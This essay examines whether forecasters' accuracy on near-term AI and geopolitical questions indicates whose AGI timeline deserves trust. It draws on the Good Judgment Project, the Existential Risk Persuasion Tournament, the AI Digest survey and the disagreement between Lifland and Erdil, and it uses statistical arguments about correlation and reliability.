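Carrying old forecasts forward is harder to justify for people who never agreed to it. Users of GJ Open know that a forecast stands until they replace it, but a researcher who answered one survey in 2016 didn't promise to keep the answer up to date and may have changed their mind long ago. It seems fairer to score such a person only against others who answered at the same time. For forecasters who publish updates, a scorer could choose a fixed day each year, compare the forecasts in effect on that day, and report the early years separately from the late ones.

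## Whether near-term accuracy shows whose AGI date to trust

Suppose forecaster A has beaten forecaster B on many AI questions that resolved within three years, by more than luck can explain. A expects AGI in 2031 and B expects it in 2045. A's record favors 2031 only if skill at short-range questions lasts, if it extends to events many years away, and if the two dates differ because of something the short-range questions tested. There is good evidence that skill lasts and some evidence that it extends to longer horizons. But forecasters' AGI dates often differ for reasons that no benchmark question has tested.

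### How well forecasting skill persists

Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical tournament. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) of Tetlock's book on superforecasters gives a correlation of 0.65 between people's accuracy in one year and the next. About 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the same 70% but also reports some regression towards the average.

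The project itself caused part of this persistence by putting each year's best performers into elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The superforecasters' later scores reflect the teams and the practice as well as the ability they had shown alone.

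Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, avoid this problem by studying 515 people from the same tournament who forecast alone. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and compared accuracy on the two halves. They also collected correlations from other studies. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two randomly chosen forecasters, the one who is more accurate on one set of questions is also more accurate on the other. For normally distributed scores with correlation r, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

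| Sets of questions compared | Correlation | Same forecaster ahead on both |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves of one person's questions | 0.74 | 77% |
| Successive seasons of the tournament (ranks) | 0.37 and 0.44 | 62% and 65% |
| Two sets in a later tournament, in two groups of people | 0.36 and 0.54 | 62% and 68% |
| Short-term and long-term questions (Tetlock's political experts) | 0.44 and 0.53 | 65% and 68% |
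| Inside and outside the expert's specialty (Tetlock's political experts) | 0.31 and 0.39 | 60% and 63% |

The correlation between random halves is probably the highest because both halves come from the same period. A forecaster who had time to follow the news that year had it for both halves. The correlation between seasons is closer to what a reader of AI forecasts needs, since it relates past accuracy to later accuracy.

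The figures for the later tournament come from *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), which describes forecasting skill as a stable trait. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* makes the stronger claim that a one-hour test, which Himmelstein helped develop, now explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy "about a wide variety of events". If forecasting ability is that general, it would be surprising if it didn't help at all with predicting when AGI will arrive.

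Other ways of choosing a forecaster do much worse than track records. Among Atanasov and Himmelstein's 515 forecasters, accuracy had a correlation of 0.00 with people's ratings of their own expertise and 0.01 with having an advanced degree. The correlation was 0.10 for scores on a test of political knowledge and 0.27 for intelligence tests. Credentials are therefore likely to be a weaker guide than track records.

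### From months to decades

The tournament's questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, and an AGI date 15 years away is nearly 70 times as far off. When the Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters for its 2022 tournament on existential risk, it said they had been accurate "over short time horizons".

Tetlock's older study of political experts is the best evidence that forecasting skill carries over from short-term to long-term questions. Experts who were better calibrated on short-term questions tended to be better calibrated on long-term ones, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation was 0.44 for discrimination, or giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Even so, someone who picked the better short-term forecaster of two would have picked the worse long-term forecaster about a third of the time. Both sets of questions were also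 about politics, whereas judging an AGI forecast by someone's short-term record usually involves a change of subject too.

A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that superforecasters earned their status on near-term political events, which may not prepare them to forecast a new technology over a longer period. The objection about subject matter is weaker against someone whose record is in AI benchmarks, but that record is still short-term.

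Feedback may matter more than either. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project could see their scores on a leaderboard and correct bad habits within months. People who forecast AGI dates have had hardly any such feedback. They can learn from resolved questions how quickly benchmark scores rise, but not how long it will then take to reach AGI.

Tournaments also partly measure diligence. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that accuracy was more consistent for people's last forecasts on each question (a correlation of 0.83 between halves) than for their first (0.68). They suggest that this reflects how much effort people put into updating, but later updates can't improve an AGI date that a government has to act on now. Diligence is only part of the skill, though, because accuracy on first forecasts in one half still had a correlation of 0.62 with overall accuracy in the other.

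### Accuracy and risk estimates in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed a direct test, because the same people answered short-run questions and estimated risks up to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' risk estimates. It also calculated the correlations between accuracy and estimates of several long-term risks, which were all close to zero and not significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

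Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Four months of discussion did not settle the matter either, as both groups barely changed their views.

There may be a link even when the measured correlation is near zero. With n people, the standard error of such a correlation is about 1/√(n − 3), which for 169 people is 0.078. The true value could be about 0.15 higher or lower than the estimate.

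Noise in the accuracy scores also shrinks the correlation. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a score that comes from lasting differences between people. It equals the correlation that the scores would have with scores on an equivalent set of questions. If two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, then on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Suppose the tournament's accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.3. This is a guess, set a little below the lowest figure for the geopolitical tournaments because most of the participants were selected for their skill or expertise, and similar people are harder to tell apart. If the risk estimates contain no noise, a true correlation of 0.5 between accuracy and risk estimates would appear as 0.5 × √0.3, or about 0.27.

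| True correlation | Average observed correlation | Chance of a significant result with 169 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% |

On these assumptions, the tournament would probably have detected a strong link, so its result is evidence against one. But even an observed correlation of exactly zero would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.28. The risk estimates may be noisy too, since people asked for the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe may well give a different number a month later. If those estimates have a reliability of 0.5, the limit rises to about 0.39.

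The calculation also treats only the people as a sample. All 169 were scored on the same 38 outcomes, and different outcomes could have produced a different correlation. Specialists, who were more worried about AI, did better on the four published AI results, so a correlation based on AI questions alone might be higher, but four related results are too few to rely on.

Even a precisely estimated zero correlation between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their AGI dates would leave open whether accurate forecasters are better at judging the long run. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, the accurate forecasters all say 2040, and the inaccurate ones split evenly between 2030 and 2050. Both groups have the same average date, so the correlation is zero, even though the accurate forecasters are right and the others are ten years off.

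Risk estimates also differ from AGI dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and trusts its developers may put the risk by 2100 at almost nothing, while someone who expects it in 2070 and thinks nobody will be able to control it may put the risk at 30%. The tournament's result doesn't show which of them was better at short-run questions about AI.

### Accuracy and HLMI dates in the AI Digest survey

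The AI Digest survey for 2025 did ask participants when they expected HLMI. Epoch AI compared the benchmark scores of those who expected it by 2030 with the scores of those who expected it later. The early group averaged −0.014 and the later group +0.059, where higher is better. The medians were +0.023 and +0.088. A t-test comparing the averages gave a p-value of 0.39.

The gap of 0.073 is small on a leaderboard where scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085, so the 95% interval runs from 0.09 in favour of the early group to 0.24 in favour of the later one. As in the tournament, this interval accounts for chance in who took part but not in how five related benchmarks turned out.

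People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who didn't, but the year's results gave neither group much of an advantage. Two of the five outcomes were almost exactly at the median forecast, two were above it and one was below. When an outcome is near the median, high forecasts miss by about as much as low ones. A year of much faster or slower progress could have made one group more accurate even if both were equally skilled.

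The comparison also included few people with long timelines. Half the participants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four fifths of the later group expected it in the 2030s. Splitting participants at 2030 groups a forecaster who says 2031 with one who says 2070 rather than with one who says 2030. Because hardly anyone expected HLMI around 2060, the survey provides little evidence about whether benchmark accuracy favours 2030 over 2060.

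### Agreeing on benchmarks and differing on AGI

People with later AGI dates don't always expect slower benchmark progress, which limits what benchmark records can show about whose date to trust. Epoch AI points out that they may instead think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards HLMI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, the *AI 2027* co-author, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

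Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 when the two were compared. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could fully automate remote work. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, although they expect AI to eventually cause explosive economic growth. Lifland's scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. Two people can therefore forecast the same benchmark scores for next year and still disagree by well over a decade about when AGI will arrive.

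The disagreement can be written as a sum:

AGI date = date when AI masters the benchmarks + time from then to AGI

If forecasters A and B both expect AI to master today's benchmarks in 2028, but A expects AGI three years after that and B expects it 17 years after, their AGI dates are 2031 and 2045. Both could have perfect records on benchmark forecasts, and the 14-year gap would remain. If A instead expected mastery in 2028 and B in 2042, and both expected AGI three years later, their benchmark records would be highly relevant to whose AGI date to trust.

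The same split appears in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Lifland and his colleagues wrote with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think superhuman scores on SWE-bench would mean AI could start replacing software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Lifland's side agrees that the gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness is important, so the two sides disagree partly about its size.

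Having more information about AI doesn't necessarily make people agree more about timelines. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively.

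Cotra later came third in the AI Digest survey and Kokotajlo came 41st, but their ranks alone aren't enough to favor her later AGI date over his. The forecasts she published on Planned Obsolescence were too high on benchmarks, which suggests a later AGI date, and much too low on revenue, which suggests an earlier one. Her rank doesn't show which error should count for more.

### Questions that would separate the forecasters

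A near-term question can help us choose between two AGI forecasts only if the reasoning behind them leads to different probabilities. If forecasters A and B both give an event an 80% chance, the outcome favours neither. If A gives it 70% and B gives it 20%, the evidence favours A by 3.5 to one if the event happens and B by about 2.7 to one if it doesn't. Five or six independent questions like that would typically bring the evidence to 20 to one in favour of whoever was right. If the probabilities were 55% and 45%, it would take about 150 questions.

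The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions in a project with 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers they expected to change their views the most. The same method would work for AGI dates. Each forecaster would say in advance how far a given answer would move their date, so they could not decide afterwards that the question had never mattered.

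An obvious subject on which to test Lifland and Erdil is how much AI speeds up AI research. Binksmith and colleagues call this a typical point of disagreement about whether progress will accelerate. Their survey used RE-Bench as an indicator, but Epoch AI objects that the benchmark's tasks are much tidier than real research, with quick feedback and few things happening at once. Measuring how much faster a company's researchers work with AI would be a better test, but companies would have to release the data.

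The AI Futures Project has moved in this direction. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) says that relying on METR's time horizon has "huge weaknesses", since it is unclear what task length, if any, would correspond to an AI that can replace a company's programmers. The update turns to revenue and to uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. Revenue could help distinguish between the two forecasters' views, because Erdil expects its growth to slow as the industry gets larger. One year of fast growth would still be weak evidence against him, since the two views diverge more over several years than over one.

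Existing surveys also allow better tests of transfer. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to forecast both AGI timelines and the METR time horizon at the end of 2026. Once the time-horizon question resolves, the institute can compare panelists' accuracy with their AGI dates instead of their risk estimates, although accuracy on one benchmark will be a very noisy measure of skill. The AI Futures Project has promoted a 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey. Comparing the scores of people who answered in both years would show whether skill at forecasting AI persists as it does in geopolitics.

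The tournament questions that resolve in 2030 will test accuracy over eight years. Some concern AI's effects outside benchmarks, such as labour force participation in rich countries and the share of the US economy from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

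Comparing accuracy in 2030 with accuracy on the first 38 questions will be a more direct test than comparing it with beliefs, but both sets of scores will be noisy. If each set has a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.15, and with 169 people the chance of a significant result is only about one half. The institute could correct for the noise by dividing the observed correlation by 0.3, but that would widen the margin of error from 0.15 to about 0.5. It can't recruit more people because forecasts closed in 2022, so the test's precision will depend on how many of the remaining questions resolve clearly and how different they are from one another.
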